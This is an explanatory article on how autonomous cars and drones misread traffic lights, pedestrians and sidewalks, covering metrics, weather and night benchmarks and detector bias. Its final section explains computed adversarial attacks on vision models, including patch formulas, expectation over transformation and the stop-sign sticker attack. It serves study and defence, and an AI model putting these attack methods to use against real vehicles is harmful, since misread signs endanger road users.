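# How reliably autonomous cars and drones read city streets: misread signals, pedestrians and sidewalks, and how they are tested

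## How cars and drones read a street from camera images

In an autonomous car or drone, software does some or all of the work of a driver or pilot. It takes readings from cameras, and often from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), builds a description of the surroundings, and uses it to compute steering, speed and braking. The software interprets camera images mostly with neural networks. Engineers train these networks on many images that people have labelled, rather than writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like, and hope that the networks will also give the right labels on the street.

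The software usually interprets the street correctly, but it sometimes labels a red light as green, misses a person in a dark coat, or labels a strip of sidewalk as road. Each of these is a misreading, meaning a wrong output about the scene. The effect of a misreading depends on how the rest of the vehicle uses that output.

The simplest vision model is a classifier, which assigns one label, such as "red light", to an image or part of one. A detector finds objects in a whole image and gives each a box, a label and a confidence score. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel as road, sidewalk, person and so on. This suits things without a neat outline, such as sidewalks, because a box around one would also include much of the street. Tracking then joins detections from successive frames into one object with a position and a history. A map supplies whatever stays the same from day to day. These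 parts and the sensors make up the perception system. Its output goes to the planner, which computes a path and a speed.

Autoware's *Perception Component Reference Implementation Design*, the documentation of an open-source driving system, shows how much of this rests on more than cameras. Its main detector of cars and people works mostly on lidar, so a camera error about a pedestrian may run into a contradicting measurement. The colour of a traffic light has no such backup. As *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* points out, sonar, radar and lidar are no use here, because the state of a standard light is only visible. (Some lights also broadcast their state by radio, and Autoware can use that signal where it exists.)

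A drone follows much the same steps as a car, but its camera points down for landing and its map has no stop lines. It also relies more on segmentation, which identifies empty patches of ground for the planner.

### One red light, from lens to brake

Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* describes each step in Apollo 2.0, an early version of Baidu's open-source driving software. It is old, but plain enough that it's easy to see where things can go wrong.

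Before processing any image, the software checks the map for a traffic light ahead. It takes the light's four corner points in three dimensions and projects them into the camera image using the car's estimated position and the camera's calibration. If any of these inputs is off, the projected box lands beside the real light. Autoware by default allows for one degree of sideways vibration. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one degree is about 17 pixels, while a 30 cm signal lens 100 m away is 3 pixels across. The search region therefore has to be many times larger than the light and may well contain other lights. A temporary signal at a building site isn't on the map, so it gets no search region.

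Apollo 2.0 then chooses between two cameras, a telephoto for distant lights and a wide-angle for bends and close range. It picks the one with the longest lens whose frame should contain every light, according to the projection. Because this choice doesn't depend on the image itself, a bad projection can lead it to select a camera whose view doesn't include the light.

A detector then searches the region and draws boxes around possible traffic lights. If it finds none, the light's status becomes "unknown". It may also box a brake lamp or the signal for the neighbouring lane by mistake.

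A classifier gives each box four probabilities, for black, red, yellow and green. It outputs the colour with the highest probability if that probability is large enough, and otherwise outputs black, which means "not certain". The dangerous error is a wrong colour with a high probability, and how often this happens depends heavily on the earlier steps. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) reports a simple colour rule that agreed with human annotators on 97.81% of 11,318 lights, with yellow the main source of error. The rule got about 250 lights wrong even though existing annotations gave it the exact pixels of each light, so it never had to find one. One likely cause is that its hue ranges for red and yellow overlap.

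The last step in Apollo uses earlier readings to correct the colour of a traffic light. If yellow is detected straight after red, the software changes it back to red for safety. If the current reading is black or unknown, the software can output the last known colour, which helps when the light flickers or a passing truck blocks the view. But if glare hides a change from green, the software can keep reporting green after the light has changed.

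Autoware combines traffic-light readings from several cameras. Its fusion module converts each confidence $p$ into log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and adds these up for each colour. In the documentation's example, two cameras report green at 0.95 and 0.94, and another reports red at 0.95. Green scores 2.94 + 2.75 = 5.69 and red scores 2.94, so the module chooses green. Adding scores makes sense if the cameras err independently, but if the same low sun washes out two of them, one error counts twice.

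A system can read a light's colour correctly and still misread the signal if that light is meant for another lane. *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a junction where, even after a system has found every light and its colour, it is hard to tell which one governs the car's own lane. A common fix is again to use the map, as Autoware does by storing each light with its lane and stop line. *One Perception, All Maneuvers* (2026) argues that most methods don't determine which manoeuvres the signal permits, which is what a planner needs. Colours and arrows must still be converted into permissions, and that extra step can introduce mistakes.

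According to Autoware's *Traffic Light*, the planner treats a missing reading as a signal to pass if the software has never found the mapped light, but as a signal to stop if it found the light earlier and the reading has since timed out. The planner also treats a stop signal shorter than a set time as "pass", to prevent jerky braking. This filters out a false red that lasts one frame, but would also filter out a true red that the camera caught for only one frame.

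### The forms a misreading can take

A model reading a street from camera images can miss an object, detect one that isn't there, or give a real object the wrong label or location.

| | Signals | Pedestrians | Sidewalks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | A red light in front of a low sun gets no box | A person behind a parked van gets no box | A narrow sidewalk is absent from the output |
| Invented | A brake lamp becomes a red light | A figure on a poster becomes a person | A pale strip of roadway becomes sidewalk |
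| Wrong label | Red comes out as green | A person pushing a bicycle becomes a cyclist | A sidewalk becomes a driveway |
| Wrong place | The turn lane's light goes to the straight lane | A person on the kerb appears in the lane | The kerb line sits half a metre too far out |

The rows overlap for sidewalks. Segmentation must label every pixel, so a missed sidewalk is always labeled as something else. The rows also overlap in practice for pedestrians. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016), which sorted 402 false detections and 148 misses by hand, counts a badly placed box as a false detection.

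### How testers count errors

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with boxes that people drew. The usual rule for a match is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection*, an evaluation of sixteen detectors on film from Los Angeles traffic and other datasets, required an IoU above 0.5. A matched box is a true positive (TP), a leftover detection is a false positive (FP), and a leftover person is a false negative (FN). Then

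$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\quad \text{miss rate}=\frac{FN}{TP+FN}=1-\text{recall},\quad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

Suppose 100 people appear in a set of images and the detector draws 90 boxes, 80 of which match. Recall is 80%, the miss rate is 20%, and precision is 80/90, or 89%. Raising the confidence a box needs to count usually improves precision but worsens the miss rate, so neither number alone is enough to judge a detector. Dollár and colleagues therefore plot the miss rate against false positives per image. At 30 frames a second, one false positive in ten images means three false detections every second, which is one reason a well-designed planner doesn't brake for a detection in a single frame.

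Segmentation uses the same ratio for pixels. For sidewalks, it is the number of pixels that both the model and the annotator label as sidewalk, divided by the number that at least one of them labels as sidewalk. Mean IoU is the average of this ratio over all classes. It can be high even when the model mislabels the thin strip along the kerb that matters to a car.

These scores also depend on whether misses are counted by frame or by person. A miss rate of 20% per frame could mean that the detector misses everyone in one frame out of five, which tracking can largely correct. It could also mean that the detector never finds one person in five, and tracking cannot recover someone who was never detected. A component that scores well on its own can also perform poorly in a full system. Dollár and colleagues found that a classifier's score on cropped windows correlated only weakly with its score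 as a detector on full images.

### A pedestrian 43 pixels tall

In a simple camera model, an object's height in pixels is $h = fH/d$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $H$ the object's true height and $d$ its distance from the camera. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7 m tall pedestrian 40 m away appears about 43 pixels tall.

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car covers those 40 m in 2.9 s. Suppose the brakes engage 0.5 s after the system settles on a reading, and the car then slows at 7 m/s², which assumes hard braking on a dry road. The car travels 6.9 m during the delay and $v^2/2a$ = 13.8 m while braking, about 21 m in all. If the system settles on a correct reading less than 21 m from the pedestrian, the car can't stop in time. It therefore has about 1.4 s, while the car moves from 40 m to 21 m away, to establish that a person is in its lane. The pedestrian is small in the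 image throughout, reaching only 82 pixels in height at 21 m. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 31 m and the time shrinks to 0.65 s.

Dollár and colleagues did a similar calculation for a camera of this focal length and concluded that detection matters most for pedestrians between 30 and 80 pixels tall. About 69% of the pedestrians in their footage fell in that range, where most detectors of the day did poorly. Those detectors are long obsolete, and a sharper camera puts more pixels on the same person, but a person still takes up fewer pixels at a greater distance. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* examined why small figures were hard to detect and concluded that the cause was the small number of pixels, rather than blur or poor contrast.

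The IoU rule seems odd at this size. A box 43 pixels tall is about 18 wide, so a sideways shift of 6 pixels, or 24 cm at 40 m, lowers the IoU to 0.5 and the match fails. The error then counts as both a miss and a false positive, though it would hardly affect a planner.

### Accidents, attacks and two meanings of "robust"

Some misreadings have accidental causes, such as fog, glare, a dirty lens, or a kind of vehicle missing from the training images. Others are caused deliberately, as when someone computes a pattern that will make the system misclassify a sign, prints it, and sticks it on the sign. Robustness needs to be defined differently for accidental and deliberate causes.

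Accidents are a matter of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define the matching kind of robustness as an average. If $f$ is the model, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label and $c$ a corruption such as snow or motion blur, drawn roughly as often as it occurs in the world, the quantity is

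$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\,P(f(c(x))=y)\,\big].$$

An attacker does not draw at random. The worst-case definition fixes a set $D$ of allowed changes, for instance every change that moves no pixel by more than 8/255 of the brightness range, and asks how often the model survives all of them:

$$P\big(f(x+d)=y \ \text{ for every } d \in D\big).$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich instead define the worst case as the lowest accuracy that any single change can cause across all images. This is a milder test than letting an attacker choose a different change for each image. For example, if one change makes the model misread only the first of two images and another makes it misread only the second, accuracy is 50% under either change, but an attacker who can choose per image reduces it to zero.

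A model with high average accuracy can still fail in the worst case. If each image has 1,000 allowed changes and exactly one of them fools the model, the model is right 99.9% of the time when the change is picked at random. It is always wrong against an attacker, who picks the one that fools it. Good worst-case accuracy doesn't guarantee a high average either. A model could withstand every change of up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, and still fail badly in fog, because fog alters pixels by far more than that and lies outside $D$.

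*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors under both adversarial attacks and image corruptions. Segmentation models that resisted attacks better also tended to resist corruptions better, but the correlation was not strong and appeared under only one of the two measures of attack size. Under the other measure, attacks of 8/255 made almost every model fail completely. Detectors showed no correlation, but this is limited evidence that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated. The main corruption score uses the corruption each model handled worst, and nearly all the detectors did so badly on it that their scores varied little, though the findings reportedly hold for averages too. The main results also come from general photo collections rather than street scenes.

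Training a model against attacks does not guarantee that it will handle other changes in its images either. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes earlier work in which such training lowered accuracy under distribution shift, but finds specific conditions in which adversarial changes raise it. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still helped considerably with ordinary disturbances. Claims that a model is robust should therefore specify whether they mean against attacks or against ordinary changes in the images, since results for one may not hold for the other.

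### Who is supposed to catch the error

If the chain reads a red light as green, what happens next depends on whether a human or the software is responsible for driving. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the software handles steering and speed while a human supervises at all times. SAE calls this "partial driving automation", but it is more commonly known as driver assistance. At Levels 3 to 5, the software performs the complete driving task, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS).

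Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a manual page for a driver-assistance feature, makes the driver responsible at all times for whether the car stops. If the software misreads the light, the driver should brake. SAE's levels describe the role that the design gives the human, not how well the human performs it, so a driver who has stopped watching the road still counts as the driver. An automated driving system (ADS) has no driver supervising its perception system. At Level 3, a human must still take over if prompted, according to *Driving Automation Definitions* by Newly Possible, but a confident misreading gives the software no reason to issue a prompt.

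The level applies to the feature in use, not the vehicle, so one car can be at Level 2 on one street and Level 3 on another. Each feature also has an operational design domain, which is the set of places, weather, speeds and times in which its developer means it to work. One feature might cover freeway traffic jams, another a single neighbourhood in good weather. Newly Possible treats the level and the domain together as a promise to the public. On that view, if a system meant for clear days misreads a street in a blizzard, the main failure is that it was operating outside its domain. But a developer who promises night driving must deliver a system that reads streets at night, even if nearly all of its training images show daylight.

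## Tests on recorded images: weather, darkness and unfamiliar people and objects

Recorded images let testers check, without driving a car, whether a model trained on daylight photographs can also read a street at night. They run the model on a fixed set of photographs that people have labelled, change one condition, such as adding fog or swapping day for night, then run it again and measure how much the score drops. Anyone with the same photographs can repeat the test, but it is difficult to change only one condition.

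Software can do that by altering the photographs themselves. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, took the 15 corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed for classifiers and applied them to three photo collections for detectors. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as compression, each at five strengths. One of the collections was Cityscapes, photographs of mostly German streets, and its corrupted version is called Cityscapes-C. The score $P$ was average precision (AP), which averages a detector's precision over the range of recall as testers lower the confidence that a box needs to count. If $P_{c,s}$ is the score under corruption $c$ at strength $s$, then

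$$\text{mPC}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s}P_{c,s},\qquad \text{rPC}=\frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The first number is the mean performance under corruption, and the second is the share of the clean score that survives.

On Cityscapes, the AP of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector of the time, fell from 36.4 to 12.2, about a third of its original value. The same detector kept 60% of its AP on PASCAL VOC, a collection of simpler everyday photographs. Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in Cityscapes, which is consistent with how small distant pedestrians appear in images. But part of the difference may come from the scoring, which was more lenient on PASCAL VOC and accepted any box with an IoU above 0.5. On COCO, a general collection scored as strictly as Cityscapes, the detector kept 50%.

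These averages give every corruption the same weight, whether it is fog or a compression fault. A model can therefore improve its average without getting better in fog, so a developer whose cars drive in a foggy city needs the separate score for each corruption.

A stronger backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features for the later stages, helped. So did repainting the training photographs in the textures of random paintings, which presumably makes a network rely less on texture and more on shape. The benchmark's rules forbid training on the test corruptions. Earlier work had found that training on one kind of distortion doesn't carry over to others, so allowing it would defeat the purpose of the test.

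### Added fog and real fog

Tests with artificial weather are useful only if they predict how models perform in real weather. Michaelis and colleagues report that models that improved on artificially corrupted images also improved on images with "natural" distortions. But one of their natural tests was Foggy Cityscapes, whose fog is also synthetic, though more realistic.

In Foggy Cityscapes, an object at distance $d$ keeps a share $e^{-\beta d}$ of its contrast, where the attenuation coefficient $\beta$ sets how fast light fades with distance. At the densest setting, 0.02 per metre, a pedestrian 40 m away keeps 45% of their contrast and one 150 m away keeps 5%. Recent models still perform well in this fog. *LiDSeg* (2026), which uses fog removal to guide the training of a segmentation model, reports a mean IoU of about 74% at the densest setting, less than 3 points below its clear-weather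 score.

Real fog was harder for the models of 2021. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove around Switzerland and collected 4,006 images, split almost evenly between fog, night, rain and snow, keeping only stretches where the condition was intense. In their real fog, a model trained on the synthetic fog of Foggy Cityscapes scored 45.6%. The best model trained only on clear Cityscapes images scored 46.4%, so the synthetic fog gave no visible advantage. A model that had also trained on real fog reached 51.2%. The comparison is rough because the models differ in more than their training images, but it is a reason not to assume that the drop reported in *LiDSeg* would be as small on a foggy road.

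The overall drop on ACDC was much larger than any drop in the synthetic fog. HRNet, then one of the strongest segmentation models, was trained on Cityscapes and scored 80.4% there, but only 35.3% on ACDC overall and 20.6% on its night images. Some of that loss must come from the different camera and country, but those differences can't explain why HRNet scored twice as high in Swiss rain (44.8%) as in Swiss darkness.

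Training on ACDC recovered most of the loss, bringing HRNet to 75.0%. A version trained on both collections did about equally well on ACDC and improved slightly on Cityscapes. HRNet ranked first among four models trained on ACDC, but with clear-weather training only, it scored below the older RefineNet. A developer who chose a model by its clear-weather score could therefore have picked a worse one for winter. A model trained only on night images scored between 50% and 59% in fog, rain and snow, while models trained in one of those conditions scored between 38% and 46% at night. Training in rain helped more than training at night for fog (65.2%) and snow (63.5%).

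Sakaridis and colleagues also trained a separate copy of one model, DeepLabv3+, for each condition and tested it in that condition. Its IoU for the classes that matter most here was as follows, in per cent:

| Condition | Road | Sidewalk | Person | Traffic light | Mean of all 19 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 93.8 | 77.4 | 53.5 | 68.2 | 68.7 |
| Night | 94.7 | 75.9 | 67.4 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
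| Rain | 92.8 | 77.4 | 70.8 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Snow | 91.9 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 70.5 |

People are hardest to segment in fog, traffic lights are hardest at night, and sidewalks are hardest in snow. The mean in the last column does not show these differences.

Newer detectors still lose a lot of accuracy in the dark. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American driving collection, and tested them on ACDC without further training. Three were from the YOLO family of fast detectors, and the others were Faster R-CNN and DETR, which uses a transformer. The largest drop, at night, was 62.9% of the clear-weather score. DETR did worst overall, keeping an average of 69% of its clear-weather score across the four conditions.

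Leaving bad weather out of the training data doesn't quite isolate its effect, although Mahin and colleagues argue that it does, because the country and the camera change along with the weather. ACDC includes clear-weather photographs of the same Swiss streets, and a drop measured from those would be closer to the effect of weather alone. Some scores also depend on very few objects. The night images contain 2,000 cars but only 22 trucks, and those trucks determine a quarter of the night score because it averages four classes equally. The fog images contain only 23 buses. The study also lists 1,661 rainy images, although ACDC's makers annotated only 1,000, which makes the rain result hard to interpret. The finding that detectors get much worse at night is believable, because segmentation also got much worse at night in ACDC's original tests, but the exact figure of 62.9% deserves little weight.

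Unlabelled images of bad weather can make up for much of the lack of labelled ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, report 75.7% on ACDC for a model trained on labelled clear-weather images from Cityscapes and unlabelled bad-weather images from ACDC. The best such method in Sakaridis and colleagues' 2021 comparison reached 45.7%. Much of the gain probably comes from the newer model's backbone, DINOv3, which had already been trained on an enormous number of web images. The 2021 scores are therefore a poor guide to current models, but even the newer model needed images of the weather in question.

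### Which pedestrians go undetected

Distant people are especially hard to recognize in bad weather. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute the low score for people in fog to weak contrast combined with the few pixels that distant people occupy. A parked car or a hedge makes recognition harder still by hiding part of the body. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a test of eight detectors, found that hiding the lower body hurt detection more than hiding the upper body or head. The lower body is also the part that a parked car usually hides.

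In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues ran eight research detectors on 8,311 street photographs to compare results across groups of people. They labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children, and recorded gender for 16,070 people. The skin-tone comparison used 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, all from BDD100K, with labels that originated in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019).

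On average, the detectors missed 47% of children and 27% of adults, and all eight missed a larger share of children. The sample included 591 children, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Size probably explains much of the difference between children and adults. Li, Sarro and colleagues show that children have smaller boxes than adults and that missed pedestrians have smaller boxes than detected ones. They did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, which would show whether anything besides size is involved. The cause hardly matters for a car, because detecting a child later leaves it less time to react either way. In the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h, the adult was 43 pixels tall at 40 m, but a child of 1.1 m reaches that height only at 26 m. If the system needs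 43 pixels to find a person, it has about 0.4 seconds to confirm that the child is there, compared with 1.4 seconds for the adult.

The skin-tone result is much weaker. The preprint reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones, by an average of 7.5 points, a figure King's College London publicized in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*. But nearly all of that gap comes from two of the eight detectors. YOLOX missed 8% of light-skinned and 39% of dark-skinned pedestrians, and RetinaNet missed 11% and 39%. For the other six, the gaps range from 3.4 points in one direction to 2.7 in the other, and average about 0.2 points. The published version of the study, *Bias behind the Wheel*, keeps the finding about children but does not support the skin-tone gap. Skin tone may still matter in some detectors,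 and a 30-point gap in any one of them would be a serious fault if it is real. But the evidence doesn't support a general claim about pedestrian detectors, or about driverless cars, which the study did not test.

All groups were harder to detect in the dark, and the average miss rate for adults rose from 22% by day to 42% at night. Men and women were missed equally often by day, but at night the detectors missed 40% of women and 37% of men, a gap that was significant for six of the eight detectors. The day and night photographs come partly from different collections, so lighting isn't the only difference between them. The preprint also reports that the gap between children and adults widens at night, from 22 to 27 points, but its percentages imply that the night photographs include only 71 children. For a single detector, the margin of error on such a small group is around 10 points either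 way, so the widening could easily be due to chance.

The annotators labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, because they couldn't judge age or gender in smaller figures. With the example camera, that leaves out every adult more than 34 m away. The study also did not count false alarms. Faster R-CNN missed 7% of adults and PRNet 45%, but Faster R-CNN may have missed fewer because it drew more boxes. The study is therefore better suited to comparing how often one detector misses different groups than to choosing between detectors.

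### When sidewalk becomes road

Sidewalks have no distinctive shape for a model to recognise. Li, Liu and colleagues explain that models identify surfaces such as roads and sidewalks largely by texture, which changes with the weather. A wet sidewalk looks like asphalt, and a snow-covered one looks like a verge or the road.

A model that has seen only clear weather badly confuses sidewalks with the road. In the ACDC tests, DeepLabv2 trained on clear-weather images from Cityscapes scored 72% for road but 26% for sidewalk. After training on ACDC, the same network scored 88% and 62%. Even the copy of DeepLabv3+ trained on snow had its lowest sidewalk score in snow, 71%, which Sakaridis and colleagues attribute to confusion with the road. The road score fell less, partly because road is the larger class, so the same confused pixels make up a smaller share of it.

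Li, Liu and colleagues designed their method for this problem. It divides an image into 64 patches and copies pixels from a patch where the model predicts "sidewalk" with high confidence over sidewalk pixels in a patch where its confidence is low. It then trains the model to give the altered image the same labels as the original, so that it learns to recognize sidewalks in many textures. For unlabelled winter photographs, however, the labels come from a running average of the model itself, so the method can reinforce an error if the averaged model already labels a snowy sidewalk as road with high confidence. Earlier methods of this kind still had trouble with snow-covered sidewalks, even with DINOv3 as the backbone.

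A model can also score well on sidewalks and still make a dangerous error. Suppose an image contains 200,000 sidewalk pixels, and a model labels 10,000 of them as road and gets everything else right. Its sidewalk IoU is 190,000/200,000, or 95%. If the road covers 800,000 pixels, its road IoU is 800,000/810,000, or 98.8%. The mean IoU over 19 classes falls by only about a third of a percentage point.

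Those 10,000 pixels could be scattered along the edges of the sidewalk, where they would do little harm, or they could form one patch. For a camera 1.4 m above the ground with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a piece of sidewalk 4 m wide and 2.5 m deep, starting 10 m ahead, covers almost exactly 10,000 pixels. A piece that size could hold everyone waiting at a crossing, and a planner that relied on this output would treat the place where they stand as road. If the same patch started 20 m ahead, it would cover only about 1,500 pixels, and the sidewalk would score 99.3%. The car would have more time to correct the error, but the score improves only because the patch looks smaller.

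IoU also doesn't distinguish between labelling road as sidewalk, which might make a car slow down for no reason, and labelling sidewalk as road, which might lead the car to plan a path across the sidewalk. A map with accurate kerbs can prevent both, but not where the kerb has been moved since the map was made.

The labels contain errors, especially in bad weather, when annotators can't make out details such as the kerb in the image. Sakaridis and colleagues consider BDD100K's pixel labels for fog, night, rain and snow unreliable for this reason. For ACDC, annotators first labelled what they could recognise in the bad-weather image, then filled in the rest using the video and a clear-weather photograph of the same place. The whole process took 3.3 hours per image. The resulting labels are better, but some describe things that nobody could see in the image alone. A model may be unable to label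 those pixels correctly because of the camera's limits, which a different network won't fix.

### Objects that have no label

ACDC and Cityscapes score 19 classes. Annotators give anything else, such as a mattress or a fallen ladder, a catch-all label, and the scoring ignores those pixels. A model can therefore get a perfect score without handling any unfamiliar object correctly. In use, it must still give every pixel of the mattress one of its 19 labels, and if that label is "road", the planner treats the path as clear.

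Testers therefore also ask the model to score how unfamiliar or uncertain each pixel is. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) sets two tasks with real photographs. In the first, the model must mark any object of a kind missing from its training, anywhere in the scene. In the second, it must mark every obstacle on the road ahead, familiar or not. The second task is closer to what a planner needs, but it covers only the drivable area, so an unfamiliar object on the sidewalk doesn't count.

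The BRAVO challenge combined these photographs with ACDC and four sets of altered images. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (2024) describes a challenge meant to test whether a model's labels are right, whether its confidence is justified, and whether it detects unfamiliar input. In one track, entrants could train only on Cityscapes. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024) lists the altered images: 656 with a strange object inserted, 500 with raindrops on the lens, 329 with a random background, and 308 with lens flare. The inserted objects were of only 26 kinds, and software may leave traces around them that would not appear around real objects. A good result on these images is encouraging, but it doesn't show how a model will handle objects that nobody thought to include.

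The obvious measure of a model's uncertainty, the probability of its winning label, works poorly. Sakaridis and colleagues tested it with a score that rewards low confidence on pixels that annotators couldn't recognise from the image alone and penalises it on the others. DeepLabv3+ scored 70.0% with full confidence assigned to every pixel and 67.8% with its own probabilities. Low confidence on exactly the unrecognisable pixels would have given 73.3%. So using the probabilities was worse than using no measure of uncertainty, at least for this model and this score. The choice of model makes some difference, since in Mahin and colleagues' test, confidence matched accuracy best in the YOLO detectors.

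### What the scores leave out about traffic lights

Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can find a traffic light, but not whether it can tell the light's colour. In ACDC, "traffic light" is a single class. The 55.8% at night measures how well a model identifies the pixels that belong to a light, and a model could label those pixels perfectly and still mistake every red light for green. Mahin and colleagues tested only cars, buses, trucks and people. BRAVO's lens-flare images come closest to a test of glare, but they use the same 19 classes, so they don't test colour either.

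Studies of how well systems recognise the colour of traffic lights usually start from lights that someone has already located, as *AnchorReasoning* did. A system that must also find the lights will miss some and misread the colour of others. If a detector finds 90% of the lights and a classifier gets the colour of 97.8% of those right, the system reads 88% of all lights correctly.

Pixel scores also give more weight to nearby lights. A light 25 m away covers sixteen times as many pixels as the same light at 100 m, so the class score depends mostly on lights that the car has almost reached. A car at 50 km/h should start braking for a red light well before then. Scores grouped by distance, like those Dollár and colleagues gave for pedestrians, would be more useful.

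The labels don't connect lights to lanes either, so a model that finds the turn lane's signal gets the same credit as one that finds the signal for the car's own lane.

Neither a model nor an annotator can tell from a single photograph whether a traffic signal is flashing. A signal that flashes once a second is dark for about half of each second. A photograph taken while it is dark looks the same as one of a signal that has lost power, and a photograph taken while it is lit looks the same as one of a steady light. Drivers must respond differently in each of these three cases. Labelled video would solve this problem, and it would also show whether a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame or throughout the car's approach. ACDC's annotated images can't serve as labelled video, because those from any one drive are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart.

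## Computed attacks on signs, traffic lights and pedestrian detection

Fog and darkness degrade an image indiscriminately, but an attacker can compute which change will mislead a model most. The resulting image, called an adversarial example, can cause a misreading even when far less of it has been altered than fog would alter.

### Changing the pixels instead of the model

Most attacks use the same calculation that engineers use to train a network. In training, software compares the network's output with the correct label and computes a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. It then computes the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image's pixels, which shows whether brightening or darkening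 each pixel would push the output towards the wrong label. The attacker adjusts the pixels slightly in that direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, write the standard version of the problem as

$$\max_{x'}\ \log P(y_t\mid x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_p<\epsilon .$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, $y_t$ the wrong label the attacker wants, and $\epsilon$ the limit on the size of the change. With $p=\infty$, a common choice, the size is the largest change to any pixel, as in the 8/255 limit used earlier to define worst-case robustness. This attack is targeted because it aims for one particular wrong label. An untargeted attack only lowers the score of the correct label, and any wrong label counts as success.

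A simplified model shows how tiny changes add up. Suppose it computes a "speed limit" score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 values. If the attacker shifts each value by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 49,152 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 15.4. Shifts in random directions mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by about 0.07. Real networks are more complex, so the attacker has to keep recomputing the gradient.

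Nobody can adjust every pixel that a passing car's camera records. A physical attack changes one part of the scene, but it can change that part as much as the attacker likes. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, describe a patched image as

$$x_{\text{adv}}=m\odot\delta+(1-m)\odot x_0,$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $\delta$ the printed pattern, and $m$ a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The constraint now limits the area of the mask instead of the change in each pixel.

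### Surviving a change of view

A pattern computed for a single image often stops working when the camera moves or the light changes. According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), this led some researchers to conclude that physical attacks were not a threat. Athalye and colleagues answered with a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a range $T$ of transformations $t$, such as rotations, changes of size and changes of brightness, and optimises the average result over all of them:

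$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))-\lambda\, d(t(x'),t(x))\big].$$

The distance $d$ measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference counts. At every step, software picks a few random transformations, computes the gradient through each, and averages the gradients. The averaging removes changes that help the attack from one angle but hurt it from most others.

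Athalye and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a classifier for general photographs. Altered flat images received the intended wrong label in 96.4% of simulated views, and altered textures on computer models of solid objects did so in 83.4%. They then 3D-printed a turtle with a texture computed to make the classifier output "rifle" and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, a turtle in 2, and some other object in 16. It labelled a baseball as an espresso, the intended wrong label, in 59 photographs.

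Athalye and colleagues found that making an attack work from a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object, which is why physical patterns are plainly visible while digital ones can be almost imperceptible. The averaging also covers only the variation that the attacker included. Ji and colleagues averaged over small changes in rotation, size, brightness and contrast, but not over the loss of detail with distance. In their tests with printed signs, the attack's success rate fell as the camera moved away.

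### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known physical attack made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, computed black and white stickers that resembled graffiti by solving

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\|M\cdot\delta\|_p+\text{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i}\,J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big).$$

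The term with $\lambda$ keeps the change small, and the mask $M$ confines it to sticker-shaped areas on the sign. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term averages the loss $J$ for the target label $y^*$ over many images $x_i$ of the sign, and $T_i$ rotates and scales the stickers to match each image. These images included real photographs taken from various distances and angles, because Eykholt and colleagues thought computer-generated transformations alone might miss physical effects.

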